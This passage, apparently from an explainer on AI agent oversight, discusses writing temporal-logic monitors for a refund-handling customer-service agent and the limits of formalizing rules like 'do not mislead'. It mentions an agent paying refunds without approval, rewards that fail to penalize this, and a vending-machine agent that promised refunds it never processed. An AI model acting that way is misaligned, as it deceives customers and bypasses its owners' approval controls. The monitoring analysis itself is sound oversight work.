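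The agent needs approval for each refund and has to report any refund it pays without approval. The two rules should have separate monitors, because if they are combined in one formula, the first unapproved refund makes it permanently false and the monitor stops tracking whether the report arrives. Training should also distinguish the two rules. If the reward depends only on the second, an agent that pays without approval and then reports it scores as well as one that asks for approval.

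### Requirements without agreed propositions

"Do not mislead customers" also has a short formula, □¬misleading, but careful people can disagree about when the label "misleading" applies. This differs from the problem in the previous section, where the labelling function gets a clear fact wrong. Suppose the agent offers a voucher to a customer who is entitled to cash, and every sentence it writes is true. One reviewer may call this misleading, while another may say the customer could have asked about cash. "Do no harm" is even harder to label, since refusing a doubtful refund may harm the customer and paying it may harm the shop.

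Alamdari and colleagues, who built the TRAC monitor, warn that whoever writes a formula chooses what to monitor and whose interests come first. They refer to the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal definition fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept. They also worry that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. A company could replace "do not mislead" with "do not announce a refund before issuing it", find no violations, and advertise its agent as honest.

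Requirements that can be formalized are still worth formalizing. Alamdari and colleagues cite the argument that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria rather than vague judgments that a system is "fair" or "safe". The rule ¬announces_refund W refund covers only one kind of deception, but two auditors applying it to the same log should reach the same verdict. The rule □(promises_refund → ◇refund) would have caught the vending-machine agent that promised refunds and never processed them. Neither rule would catch the voucher offer, so the owner should keep the original instruction and have people review a sample of conversations against it.

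How much of a real rule set can formulas cover? The 92% in the survey by Dwyer and colleagues does not answer this, because most of its specifications came from people who were already using formal verification. Alamdari and colleagues give four sample rules for customer service and finance, which make a small test:

| Rule | What a formal version needs |
|---|---|
| Do not ship before the payment is confirmed | Precedence, tracked separately for each order |
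| Greet the customer warmly and give an identification number before continuing | Precedence, and a judgment of what counts as "warmly" |
| Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization | An amount, and an authorization tied to that transaction |
| Do not exceed an account's daily limit | A running total for each account and day |

The four patterns can express only the shipping rule with plain propositions, and only if each run concerns a single order. Adding identities, amounts and a clock lets them express everything in these rules except "warmly". But Alamdari and colleagues chose the rules to illustrate what a monitor can check, so an ordinary company manual probably contains more that depends on judgment.

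The larger tests give only a rough idea of how many rules the patterns can express. The contracts by Xiao and colleagues caught about 75% of the unsafe runs recorded on SOPBench, but that is a share of runs rather than rules, and SOPBench's rules come in a structured form that few companies have. There seems to be no published count for ordinary manuals, though an owner could make one by sorting the rules as in the table above. The count would not measure how much of the risk the formulas cover, since a manual may have fifty rules about refund limits and one about customers in distress.
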